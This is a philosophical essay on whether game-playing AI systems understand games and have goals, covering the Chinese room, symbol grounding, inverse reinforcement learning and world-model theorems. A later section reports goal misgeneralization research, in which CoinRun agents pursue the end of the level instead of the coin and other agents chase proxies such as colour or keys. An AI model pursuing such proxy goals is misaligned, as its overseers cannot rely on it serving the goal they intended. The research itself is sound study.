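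The claim about evidence is only as strong as the argument about what understanding is. When we find out that a ventriloquist is supplying a dummy's jokes, we stop treating the jokes as evidence that the dummy thinks. But we still believe that a comedian thinks after learning that firing neurons produce her jokes, because we take the firing of neurons to be how she thinks. Searle and his critics disagree about whether shuffling symbols is more like the ventriloquist or the neurons.

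### What a Go stone stands for

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, and not just to the people who read its output. He illustrates the problem with a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Learning Chinese as a second language from this dictionary alone would be hard, though codebreakers have done similar things by relying on languages they already knew. Someone who had to learn it as a first language would go from one meaningless string to another forever.

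Harnad proposes that some words get their meaning through the senses rather than from other words. A person learns to pick out the features that distinguish horses from everything else she might see, and "horse" becomes the name of whatever has those features. She can then learn further words from definitions. If she can also recognise young animals, for example, she can learn the word "foal" by being told that a foal is a young horse.

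A Go program has no senses of this kind. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo, takes in 6,137 ones and zeros, arranged in 17 grids of 19 by 19. Eight grids mark where its own stones stood on the current turn and the seven before it, eight do the same for its opponent's stones, and the last marks which colour is to play. A man in a Go room would receive these numbers, multiply and add for a very long time, and hand back a number that stood for one of the board's 361 points or for a pass, without knowing that he had just captured a corner.

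Harnad's problem concerns only systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he does not count neural networks among them. He suggests that networks could learn the features that ground a symbol. Neither point answers Searle's argument, because the man in his Chinese room can do a network's arithmetic as easily as he can look up characters. Lyre also points out that important classes of neural networks can compute anything a Turing machine can, so we can redescribe what they do as operations on symbols.

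Lyre distinguishes two kinds of meaning, external reference and functional role. The word "tree" refers to trees, which grammar alone can't reveal. A chess knight doesn't refer to anything. It needs to look different from the other pieces, and the rest of its meaning comes from what the rules allow it to do. Go stones also have only a functional role, so a program that has mastered that role isn't missing a further fact about what the stones stand for.

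A children's game shows how much a player can understand from the role of the symbols alone. Two players take turns to claim numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. If we write the numbers in a square, with 2, 7, 6 in the top row, 9, 5, 1 in the middle and 4, 3, 8 at the bottom, then every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three numbers do. The game therefore has the same structure as noughts and crosses. A girl who blocks every threat in the number game, and knows how to make two threats at once, understands the strategy of noughts and crosses without knowing that she does. Similarly, if Searle's symbols really could stand for dance steps throughout, the dance would have the same structure as chess, and the dancers would be playing chess.

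ImperialViolet uses this feature of games to argue against the chess room. After enough time with the rule book, the man might notice that the symbols behave like coordinates, draw a grid and start to see patterns. At some point he would be playing chess, whether or not anyone had told him its name. He might not manage this with a real program, whose instructions could be hopelessly obscure, but everything he would need is in principle in the room. The man in the Chinese room, by contrast, could study his characters for ever without finding out that one of them means "hamburger".

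Some of Searle's critics suggested putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols would be connected to things in the world. Searle answered that the man could sit inside the robot, receiving symbols from the camera and sending symbols to the limbs, without knowing that he was doing either. For Go, the suggestion seems irrelevant. When AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in 2016, a DeepMind programmer, Aja Huang, put its stones on the board. A camera and a mechanical arm would have given AlphaGo some contact with real stones, but it's hard to see what it would have learned about Go from them.

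Breakout is less clear-cut. Lyre observes that people see a bat, a ball and a wall, while DQN has never had contact with any of these, only with distributions of pixels. He thinks its network could still have something like the concepts of ball and wall, limited to their roles in the game, if analysis showed stable internal patterns that the network links to regular behaviour. People also bring outside knowledge, for example that balls bounce and walls can crumble, which makes the game easier to learn. But the program determines what a ball does in Breakout, and a player who expected it to slow down, as real balls do, would understand the game less well.

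### Whether AlphaGo plays Go

Lyre gives different answers for different programs. He thinks Deep Blue obviously did not really play chess. It searched a vast tree of possible moves, at more than 100 million positions a second on average, and judged them by rules its makers had drawn from grandmasters' knowledge. Lyre therefore considers it an example of Block's look-up machine.

The comparison is unfair because Deep Blue had to work out most of its moves during the game. A program that had them stored wouldn't have needed Deep Blue's speed. Lyre also notes that human players can't calculate on this scale and have to rely on intuition. But this shows only that Deep Blue played differently from people, and Dennett thought that difference was irrelevant to whether it was playing.

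Lyre thinks the look-up objection carries much less weight against AlphaGo, because AlphaGo largely taught itself. But a program can teach itself a look-up table. Noughts and crosses has 5,478 possible positions, and a simple learning program can start with a blank entry for each and fill in their values by playing against itself. It then chooses its moves by looking up the values it has learned. Self-teaching is therefore at most a hint that the finished program is organised in a more interesting way than a table.

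This fits better with another of Lyre's claims, that good performance is never enough to justify calling a system intelligent. He accepts human-like performance as a necessary condition, but he thinks we also need to know something about the relevant internal structure. He doesn't think there is a general answer to how much we need to know. We need this knowledge to be justified in saying that AlphaGo understands, but AlphaGo could have the right structure before anybody found it.

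So far, Lyre's argument seems to suggest that AlphaGo may well play Go, because its stones need only a role, and it may have learned that role. He then cites Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that rules exist only within a shared practice. Wittgenstein imagined a god who creates, for two minutes, an exact copy of part of England in the middle of a wilderness. In it, a man is doing just what an English mathematician does in the middle of a calculation. Lyre takes Wittgenstein to mean that this man isn't calculating, because he has no practice of mathematics around him. By the same standard, AlphaGo doesn't play Go, because it has no part in the public practice of the game.

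Lyre presents this verdict as a consequence of Wittgenstein's view, which he calls radical and controversial. He is willing to assume, for practical purposes, that a machine can know the rules of a game, and he accepts that the Alpha programs have meaning in the sense of functional role. But he denies that they have any further grounding, either in things or in a community. He thinks grounding comes in degrees, and he expects that future systems could become real members of a language community.

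The social requirement gives odd results for Go. Lyre grants translation programs an indirect social grounding because they learned from texts that people wrote. AlphaGo first learned from millions of human moves, so it seems to qualify for the same grounding, although Lyre grants it none. AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games and beat AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. If social grounding were part of understanding Go, the weaker program would have had an ingredient of understanding that the stronger one lacked. Similarly, the two-minute mathematician doesn't seem to lack understanding if he is about to carry a one and can explain why, even though we may hesitate to call what he does mathematics.

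### Giving a damn

The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't "give a damn". He was writing about language. Ordinary stories are full of guilt, folly and self-respect, and he argued that only someone who cares what becomes of her own life can make sense of them. On this view, for example, a reader who had never minded looking foolish would miss the point of most comedies.

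This argument is more convincing for stories than for games. A reader has to work out what matters in a story and why, whereas the rules of Go define winning. To see why a move is good, a player has to know what goal it serves, but she doesn't have to want to achieve that goal. A commentator can explain a game very well without caring who wins. Magnus Carlsen, the strongest chess player of his generation, has called classical chess stressful and boring, but presumably he still understands it as well as he did when he was more enthusiastic.

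Haugeland later applied a related idea to chess. He argued that a chess player has to be committed to the rules that make the game chess. If a rook seems to have moved diagonally, she doesn't simply play on. She checks whether she misread the board, and if she didn't, she protests. A Go network given an illegal position, such as one with a completely surrounded stone still on the board, would most likely produce a move as usual. That is a gap in its grasp of the game, since knowing what Go is includes recognising when something isn't Go. It would be easy to add a check for illegal positions, but Haugeland would hardly accept the check as a commitment. He would again object that the program doesn't care whether the rules are followed.

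### Taking up a goal and putting it down

*Games and the Art of Agency* (Nguyen, 2019) starts from the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. In basketball, for example, getting the ball through the hoop has little value in itself. If it did, players would use a ladder when the court was empty. They adopt the goal, and the rules that make it harder to reach, for the sake of the activity that results.

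Nguyen calls goals that players adopt only for the length of a game "disposable ends". Nobody wants green tokens before a board game starts. During the game the players try hard to get them, and afterwards they put them away in a bag. For some players, even the wish to win is temporary. Nguyen imagines turning down free racquetball lessons because they would spoil his evenly matched games with his wife, although he tries his hardest to beat her when they play.

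AlphaGo can't do anything like this. Its training fixed its goal, and its engineers decide when it plays. It can resign, but only because they programmed it to do so when its estimated chance of winning gets too low. If Suits is right about what playing is, AlphaGo doesn't play Go. But Nguyen doesn't think Suits's definition covers all play, and in any case it doesn't define understanding. A prisoner whose guard makes him play chess every evening hasn't taken up the game voluntarily, but he may still understand it very well.

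The game designer Frank Lantz argues in an online essay that no existing AI can play a game. He compares AlphaGo to a card printed with the best way to play blackjack. A person who follows the card is playing blackjack, but the card isn't, because it is a strategy, which is something players use. The dealer isn't really playing either. She has to stand on 17, and if she forgot, the players could demand a fresh start, just as tennis players could if the wind blew down the net. The casino does seem to be playing, because it chooses to offer the game, watches the results, changes the stakes or the number of decks, and can stop.

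For Lantz, the difference is that the casino can see the game from outside. The card distinguishes a six from a seven, but it couldn't distinguish blackjack from gin rummy. He thinks Go programs are stuck inside their game in the same way, citing as evidence that amateurs can repeatedly beat the strong program KataGo with the same trick. The program doesn't notice that it keeps losing. Its developers notice, mind, and change the code, which is what Lantz thinks playing a game looks like.

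Lantz's examples don't support a link between playing and understanding. He himself says that a small child who barely knows the rules is playing. Someone who follows the blackjack card is playing too, and may not know why its advice is good. The KataGo case also mixes two complaints. Falling for the trick once may well show a gap in the program's understanding of Go. Falling for it a hundred times also shows that the program carries nothing over from one game to the next, but a person who lost her memory after every game could understand Go deeply and be just as easy to fool again with the same trick.

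The casino example makes it hard to use Lantz's argument to support Searle's. A casino has no feelings, so if it counts as a player, noticing, caring and deciding must be a matter of how a system is organised. Lantz accepts this, at least insofar as he thinks engineers could solve the problem, and he distances himself from Searle's claim of impossibility. A program that recorded its results, compared several games and could stop playing a losing one would do some of what the casino does.

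### Knowing what one is doing

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe argued that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing it. If someone asks a woman why she is sawing a plank, she doesn't look down at her hands to find out whether she is. If she answers "I didn't know I was", she wasn't doing it intentionally. Whether an action is intentional also depends on how one describes it. If she knows that she is sawing a plank but not that it is Smith's, she is intentionally sawing a plank but not intentionally sawing Smith's plank.

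A move in a game can also be described in many ways. A chess player may push a pawn to free her bishop and see only afterwards that she has set a trap. She pushed the pawn intentionally but set the trap by luck, so a spectator who admired her cunning would be mistaken. A move that sets a trap is good evidence that the player understands traps only if she saw it as a trap when she made it.

DQN does badly by this standard. It has no memory of starting a tunnel, so it can tell that it is halfway through one only from the screen, like a woman who has to look at the plank. By contrast, a program that searches ahead works out a line of play in which the opponent takes the pawn and loses a rook, then moves the pawn because of that line. The trap was in the program's calculation before the pawn moved, so nobody would have to watch the board to discover that the move was a trap.

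Anscombe might not have called this knowledge, because a chess program usually can't answer the question "Why?" as the woman with the saw can. But Anscombe allowed that a cat stalking a bird has an intention, so she didn't think that having an intention required being able to put it into words. Her argument is also about acting, and it doesn't rule out understanding a game without playing it. The commentator learns what the players are doing by observation, and she may understand the game better than they do.

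### Who in the room understands chess

Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role (what causes it and what it causes), regardless of the material that plays that role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their view as the target of Searle's argument. Functionalists need not accept that every program that plays well understands. They can deny that Block's table understands, for example, because it gives good answers but has the wrong organisation. But they hold that if a program has the right organisation, it makes no difference whether a computer runs it or a man carries it out with a pencil.

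Their usual reply to the Chinese room is that the whole system understands, rather than the man. Kurzweil argued in The New York Review of Books that the man is only the central processor, and that the understanding is spread over the whole program and the billions of notes the man would have to make while running it. He added that he himself understands English, although none of his neurons does.

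Searle had already answered this in 1980. He imagined that the man memorises the rules and does all the calculations in his head. The whole system is then inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. Some functionalists reply that his head now contains two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle finds this absurd because the two aren't remotely alike. The English system knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle-squiggle" comes before "squoggle-squoggle".

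This answer isn't available in the chess room. Suppose the man memorises a chess program and uses it to give up a rook. He can't tell us why, because he doesn't know that he had one. But the calculation he carries out takes into account that the rook was pinned, what the opponent would have gained by taking it, and how the position would differ if the pin were broken. Searle would need to name something this second system doesn't know about rooks, as he could for the Chinese system and hamburgers. It doesn't know that they look like towers or that people call them rooks, but somebody could understand chess without knowing either. So a functionalist can say, strange as it sounds, that something in the man's head understands chess although the man doesn't.

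Searle also objects that the functionalist's standard is too permissive. His stomach processes information under some description, and he doesn't want to say that it understands anything. Functionalists can answer that a description counts only if it fits what the system does independently of the interpreter. The chess program's states change with the position on the board and change its moves, regardless of who is looking, while an interpreter who found a chess game in somebody's digestion would have to supply the whole game. Millhouse gave the same reason for not reading chess into ripples on a pond.

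The remaining disagreement is about consciousness. Searle told Kurzweil that his pocket calculator does sums as well as he does, or better, but without conscious thinking. ImperialViolet imagines replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with devices that behave identically, until a computer has replaced the whole brain, and doubts that anything about how the brain functions would have changed. Searle answered a similar suggestion by saying that water pipes and valves could copy the pattern of a brain's firing without understanding anything. Neither thought experiment is likely to persuade someone who already holds the opposing view.

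A person can accept that Go programs aren't conscious and still think that they understand Go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that those who reject Searle's link between understanding and consciousness might hold that a program can create understanding without consciousness. Searle supposed that Kasparov had all sorts of unconscious thoughts about his position during the match with Deep Blue, so he can't require every thought about chess to be conscious when it occurs. In later work he required that a thought could in principle become conscious. On that view, whether a program has thoughts about Go depends on whether it is the kind of thing that could be conscious, and nobody could find that out by studying how it plays.

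## Whether behaviour can identify a single goal

When the Breakout agent keeps hitting one end of the wall, it might be trying to reach the space behind the wall, break the bricks at that end or earn the points that come later. A spectator who settles on one of these goals is informally doing inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces a policy from a reward. The inverse problem is to work out, from a policy and a description of the environment, which reward the policy is best for.

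Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their condition for rewards that attach to states. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action *a*,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward for each state, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each state for an agent that follows π. P_π and P_a hold the probabilities of each next state under the policy's action and under *a*. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, the average value of the next state is at least as high under the policy's action as under any other action.

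An agent's behaviour is usually optimal under many different reward functions. It is always optimal under a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy is then equally good. Watching an agent can therefore never rule out that it is indifferent to everything that happens.

### Two sets of rewards for one corridor

Suppose a corridor has three squares, A, B and G, and an agent earns 1 for entering G, where the episode ends. The discount factor γ is 0.9. We can build a different reward by giving each square a number Φ, called its potential, and changing the reward for every move to

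R + γΦ(next) − Φ(current).

Let Φ(B) be 5, and let Φ(A) and Φ(G) be 0.

| Move | Original reward | Adjustment | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 | 4.5 |
| B to G | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 | −4 |
| B to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 | −5 |

Walking straight to G is still the best policy under the new rewards, although someone who read only those rewards would think that B was the prize and G a punishment. From A, it earns 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the original reward and 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9 under the new one. Going back and forth between A and B earns 4.5 + 0.9 × (−5) = 0 on each round trip, so the agent can't gain by collecting the 4.5 repeatedly.

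This works for any potentials, provided the final square has a potential of 0. Each move adds the discounted potential of the square it enters, and the next move subtracts the same amount. Over a whole episode, everything cancels except the potential of the starting square, which is the same for all policies. Engineers call the method potential-based shaping and use it to give an agent hints during training without changing which behaviour is best. The subtraction is essential because, if the agent kept the 4.5 it got for entering B, going back and forth for ever would be worth about 23.7, and walking to G only 5.4.

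The path from A to G therefore can't show which of the two rewards an agent has. But the two rewards may not be different goals. They rank every policy from a given starting square in the same order, and on Abel and Ho's view, a goal's meaning lies in preferences among policies. On that view, the two rewards express the same goal. Treating individual rewards as a list of what an agent wants can therefore mislead. A researcher who found the 4.5 for B stored in a program could easily conclude that the program was trying to reach B.

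### Changing the maze

Other ambiguities do concern what the agent wants. Amin and Singh describe an agent that always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. It may care only about *x*, or it may also like a square *y* and pass through it whenever *y* lies on a shortest path. One maze may not distinguish these possibilities, but the experimenter can move the walls. If the agent goes to *y* when *y* is 4 steps away and *x* is 11, it values *y*. With a discount factor of 0.8 and no rewards elsewhere, *y* must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about a fifth, of what *x* is worth.

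Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity experimental, because a further experiment can remove it. They call ambiguity representational when two rewards lead to the same behaviour in every environment, as with the rescaled rewards that Abel and Ho count as the same goal. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can make any action lead anywhere can remove all experimental ambiguity, unless the agent is indifferent to everything.

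Their method has two stages. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state in the pair. The agent likes the state it chooses at least as much as the one it rejects, so discarding the rejected states halves the candidates for its favourite. With 1,024 states, ten such experiments find the favourite, and the same procedure finds the state it likes least. The experimenter then offers the agent a choice between staying in some third state and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. If the agent is indifferent when the chance of the best is 30%, the third state is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

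Amin and Singh admit that nobody has this much control over an agent's environment. They simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a grid of 100 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. After observing the agent in a single maze, even the best of the standard methods they tried misjudged at least one square's reward by more than 5.

The theorem also makes the strong assumptions that the agent behaves optimally in every environment the experimenter builds and that its reward stays the same. Amin and Singh attach rewards to states, which excludes shaping, because shaping attaches rewards to moves. If shaping were allowed, no rearrangement of the corridor would distinguish the two sets of rewards, since the potentials cancel wherever the moves lead.

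Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, doubt that language models satisfy these assumptions. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, to move to a goal square in a fully visible grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and only one had a key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time.

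If we assume the model behaves optimally, we have to conclude that its objective gives keys a little value for their own sake. But its objective may be only to reach the goal, and it may overestimate how useful a key is, perhaps because keys usually matter in the games described in its training data. To choose between these explanations, we need to know what kinds of mistakes it makes.

### Wanting to lose and failing

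In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that behaviour alone can't identify a single goal. They divide an agent into a reward *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the agent's skills and biases. An explanation of a policy π is then any pair (*p*, *R*) for which *p*(*R*) = π.

For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. A less trivial case is a chess program that wins most of its games. Its goal may be to win and it may be good at choosing moves, or its goal may be to lose and it may be equally bad at choosing them. The reversed planner does with a reward what the original does with the opposite reward, so reversing both the planner and the reward leaves every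 move the same. More experiments wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because the moves would also match in every new position.

Preferring the simplest explanation probably won't identify the game-playing program's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the goal and of how moves are chosen given that goal. The explanation that the game-playing program's goal is to lose is about as short as the sensible one, since it needs only two extra minus signs. Other absurd explanations are probably shorter, such as that the program has no goal and just makes these moves, or that its goal is to make exactly the moves it makes. Both need only a description of the policy and a line or two more. A sensible explanation can't be much shorter than these, because it already contains everything needed to work out the policy,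 and it also has to separate the program's aims from its mistakes.

This argument depends partly on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, and that there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about which kinds of reward or planner are plausible, which they call normative assumptions, and that observation can't supply them.

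Their result damages interpretationism less than it seems to. Dennett never claimed to read goals from movements alone, because taking the intentional stance means assuming from the start that the system is rationally designed. Orseau and colleagues likewise found "it wants to win at Go" a short description because they had already defined agents as systems that choose whatever best serves their goals. But their result does mean that we can't treat this assumption as confirmed by the behaviour.

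Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about people, whose planners we can't inspect. Programmers often know part of a program's planner because they wrote it. If the code searches ahead and picks the move with the highest estimated chance of winning, the program is probably not trying to lose. DQN's code also picks the action with the highest number, but training determined which features of the input affect those numbers.

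### Predicting the next environment

An observer who assumes that an agent is rational may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new setting. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) make three assumptions that favour the observer: the agent chooses the action that its world model predicts will work best, the observer knows what counts as success for the agent, and the model is right about the effects of every action in the training environment. They call an agent weakly predictable in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

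Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In training, 40% of patients had a certain blood pressure. Among these patients, everyone given the first treatment recovered, as did half of those given the second. Doctors now want to use the system for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone this blood pressure.

The training data don't show how the other 60% would respond to each treatment once the drug had changed their blood pressure. In the worst case for the first treatment, none of them would recover under it and all would recover under the second. The first then succeeds for 40% of patients and the second for 20% + 60% = 80%, a difference of −0.4. In the best case, all of them would recover under the first and none under the second, so the difference is 100% − 20%, or +0.8. The AI's world model could contain either case, so the observer can't predict which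 treatment it will choose.

An observer can conclude more when the new situation was common in training. Suppose instead that 90% of the patients had this blood pressure, with the same recovery rates. The first treatment would then be better by at least 0.9 − (0.45 + 0.1) = 0.35, and the observer could rule out the second. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, an observer cannot rule out any action, however much training behaviour they have seen.

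The range also widens if the AI may have learned to pursue something that is only correlated with recovery. Bellot and colleagues suppose that when a patient has recovered, there is at least a 90% chance that the AI's own measure of success matches. Under this assumption, the lower limit for the first treatment falls from −0.4 to −0.64. With no assumption about how recovery and the AI's measure are related, the limit falls to −1, the lowest possible value, and the behaviour gives no information.

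### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known case of an agent pursuing such a substitute, or proxy goal, is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). Its agents played CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. A computer generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. The agents saw only the pixels, and their only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

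Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the hazards competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which an agent dies or gets stuck.

The reward was specified correctly, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. But in training, reaching the coin had always coincided with reaching the end of the level, so an agent that pursued either goal would have earned the same reward. Neither the rewards nor the agent's behaviour during training could show which goal it had learned. Langosco and colleagues suggest that moving right was easier to learn. When they placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often.

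An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so its success rate can be misleading. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports a later experiment in which a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that this small difference could simply reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. It also reports that another agent, which kept learning in the altered levels without receiving any reward there, learned to go for the coin.

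Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the original experiment with the same result. They also found that an agent trained with coins scattered over only the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere.

"It goes to the end" is still ambiguous, because the agent might be heading right or heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent went through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. But the critic, a separate part of the system that estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest value just before the wall. The coin's visibility did not discernibly affect the critic's estimates. The critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different proxies, so a researcher who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have been wrong.

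Another of their agents learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not determined whether the goal was the colour or the shape. This is the difficulty Rajcic and Søgaard raised about how finely to describe a goal. The experiment settles the choice between colour and shape but leaves others open, such as whether any yellow object would do.

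In a third game, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The agents trained with twice as many chests as keys. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. They behaved like an agent in the corridor that earned 4.5 for entering B and was never penalised for it afterwards.

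These experiments resemble Amin and Singh's, since Langosco and colleagues also changed the environment to separate explanations that had fit the same behaviour. But Amin and Singh assume that the agent works out the best behaviour for each new environment, whereas the CoinRun agent kept applying the policy it had learned. Its behaviour is good evidence that it wasn't seeking the coin, but weaker evidence that its goal was to move right, because running right could also be a habit.

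### What competence at many goals requires

An agent's behaviour can reveal much more about what it has learned of its environment if it pursues many different goals on request. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that anyone with access to such an agent's policy can work out how the environment responds to actions.

The theorem requires an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the effects of actions don't change over time. The agent sees the whole state, has at least two actions, and receives a goal as input, such as "reach this state, then that one", or a choice between two such sequences. The goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible agent's.

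An investigator can then estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given result. The error is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For example, if P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the true value at a depth of 101 and within about 0.007 at a depth of 10,001. Even an agent that usually fails must contain an accurate model if its goals are deep enough.

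In the proof, an investigator offers the agent bets. Suppose that pushing a crate on an icy floor moves it two squares 30% of the time. The investigator asks the agent to push the crate 100 times and make it slide two squares either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. The agent's actions show which option it has chosen. A perfect agent will choose "more than" when *r* is 10 and "at most" when *r* is 50, and it will switch near 30. The investigator can therefore infer the probability from the switching point without asking the agent for it.

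The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at bringing about the next state while its policy reveals nothing about these probabilities, because it only has to choose the action most likely to work. For deeper goals, they tested the method on agents in a random environment of 20 states. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions, but the method still recovered the environment with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random.

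The theorem doesn't show that DQN or the CoinRun agent has a world model, since neither accepts goals as input. It applies more naturally to agents that follow instructions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for anything from predictive models of an environment to video generators. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an approximation of how likely each action is to lead to each state. Othello-GPT's representation of the board wouldn't count under that definition, because it covers only the current state.

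A world model in this sense does not represent a goal. A planner uses a model and a goal to find a policy, inverse reinforcement learning uses a model and a policy to find a goal, and Richens and colleagues use a goal and a policy to find a model. They assume that the agent competently pursues goals the investigator has chosen. The model they recover, like Othello-GPT's representation of the board, could serve opposite goals equally well.

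The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses a model. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes one, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. Their proof applies to any policy, however the agent produces it. Suppose Block's table-searching machine had a good enough entry for every history and every goal. An investigator could then recover an accurate world model from the machine's choices, even though it only looked up entries. On Freeborn's account, the machine wouldn't understand its environment, because understanding requires that the agent itself be able to use the model.

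Even an agent that did use such a model might not know what causes what, which Woodward's account of understanding requires. Suppose that pressing a button makes a lamp light up and a bell ring at the same moment. An agent can achieve every goal involving the lamp and the bell by knowing how likely each combination is after a press. As Richens and colleagues point out, those probabilities are usually compatible with causation in either direction, so the agent needn't know whether the lamp sets off the bell or the bell sets off the lamp. If somebody removed the bulb, the agent couldn't use its model to predict whether the bell would still ring.

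## Simpler mechanisms that produce goal-like play, and how to test for them

The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin may be seeking the end of the level, or it may have a habit of running right. Most impressive play raises the same doubt, because a mechanism that represents no goal could often have produced it. As with the Breakout tunnel, the play is evidence of a goal only so far as such a rival would have been less likely to produce it. For one rival at a time, Bayes' rule gives

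odds after the test = odds before the test × P(behaviour | goal) / P(behaviour | rival).

In an example with invented numbers, an observer gives even odds to two explanations of a maze agent's behaviour, that it represents the place it is trying to reach or that it has memorised a route. Under either explanation, the agent would finish the familiar maze 95% of the time. Each success there multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, so they are still even after a thousand successes. The observer then moves the goal. An agent that represents the goal reaches it 90% of the time, and one that has memorised a route reaches it by accident 10% of the time. A single success now multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.1, making them 9 to 1 in favour of the first explanation. A single failure would instead make them 1 to 9.

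The success is evidence only against the memorised route. Suppose the goal is a flag on a red square, and the agent may just turn towards red by reflex. If the observer moved the red square along with the flag, the reflex would also succeed 90% of the time. Starting from a third each, the probabilities of the goal, the memorised route and the reflex would end up in the ratio 9 : 1 : 9, with the goal and the reflex at 47% each. To tell those two apart, the observer has to move the flag without the red square.

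### Memorised moves

The Breakout program that replays a stored list of paddle movements would miss the ball as soon as anything disturbed the game. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, built such disturbances into their tests of Atari agents. Each game began with up to 30 idle actions, and at every step the console had a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A later version of DQN still beat the built-in opponent at Pong, the table tennis game, by about 19 points in games to 21, which it couldn't have done by replaying a fixed list.

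An agent that treats each new position like the most similar one from its training is harder to rule out, because random disturbances mostly produce positions that require much the same response. The experimenter needs a position that looks familiar but requires a different move. For example, if one of the pawns trapping a king has moved forward, the rook move that gave checkmate in the familiar position no longer does.

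### Habit

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested rats for habits, which persist whatever their outcome is currently worth. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food and received another kind free. The experimenters then put some rats off the food they had worked for, and the others off the free food, by making them ill after they ate it. When the rats could later press the lever but got no food, those put off the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

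The final test had to leave out the food, because if pellets had arrived, a rat could have learned during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant. Without them, it had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing brought these pellets and that these pellets were bad. The rats that had come to dislike the free food had been just as ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference between the groups.

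The same test can reveal a habit. In another experiment, rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets that became available only at varying intervals. After illness made them averse to the pellets, they ate far fewer, but they pressed as much as before while the lever produced nothing. Their pressing fell sharply only when the lever delivered pellets again.

Practice can turn goal-directed behaviour into habit. Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the pellets were devalued, while rats that had earned 500 did not. Skilled performance after long training is therefore poor evidence of a goal representation, at least in rats, because the extra practice may have removed the goal's influence.

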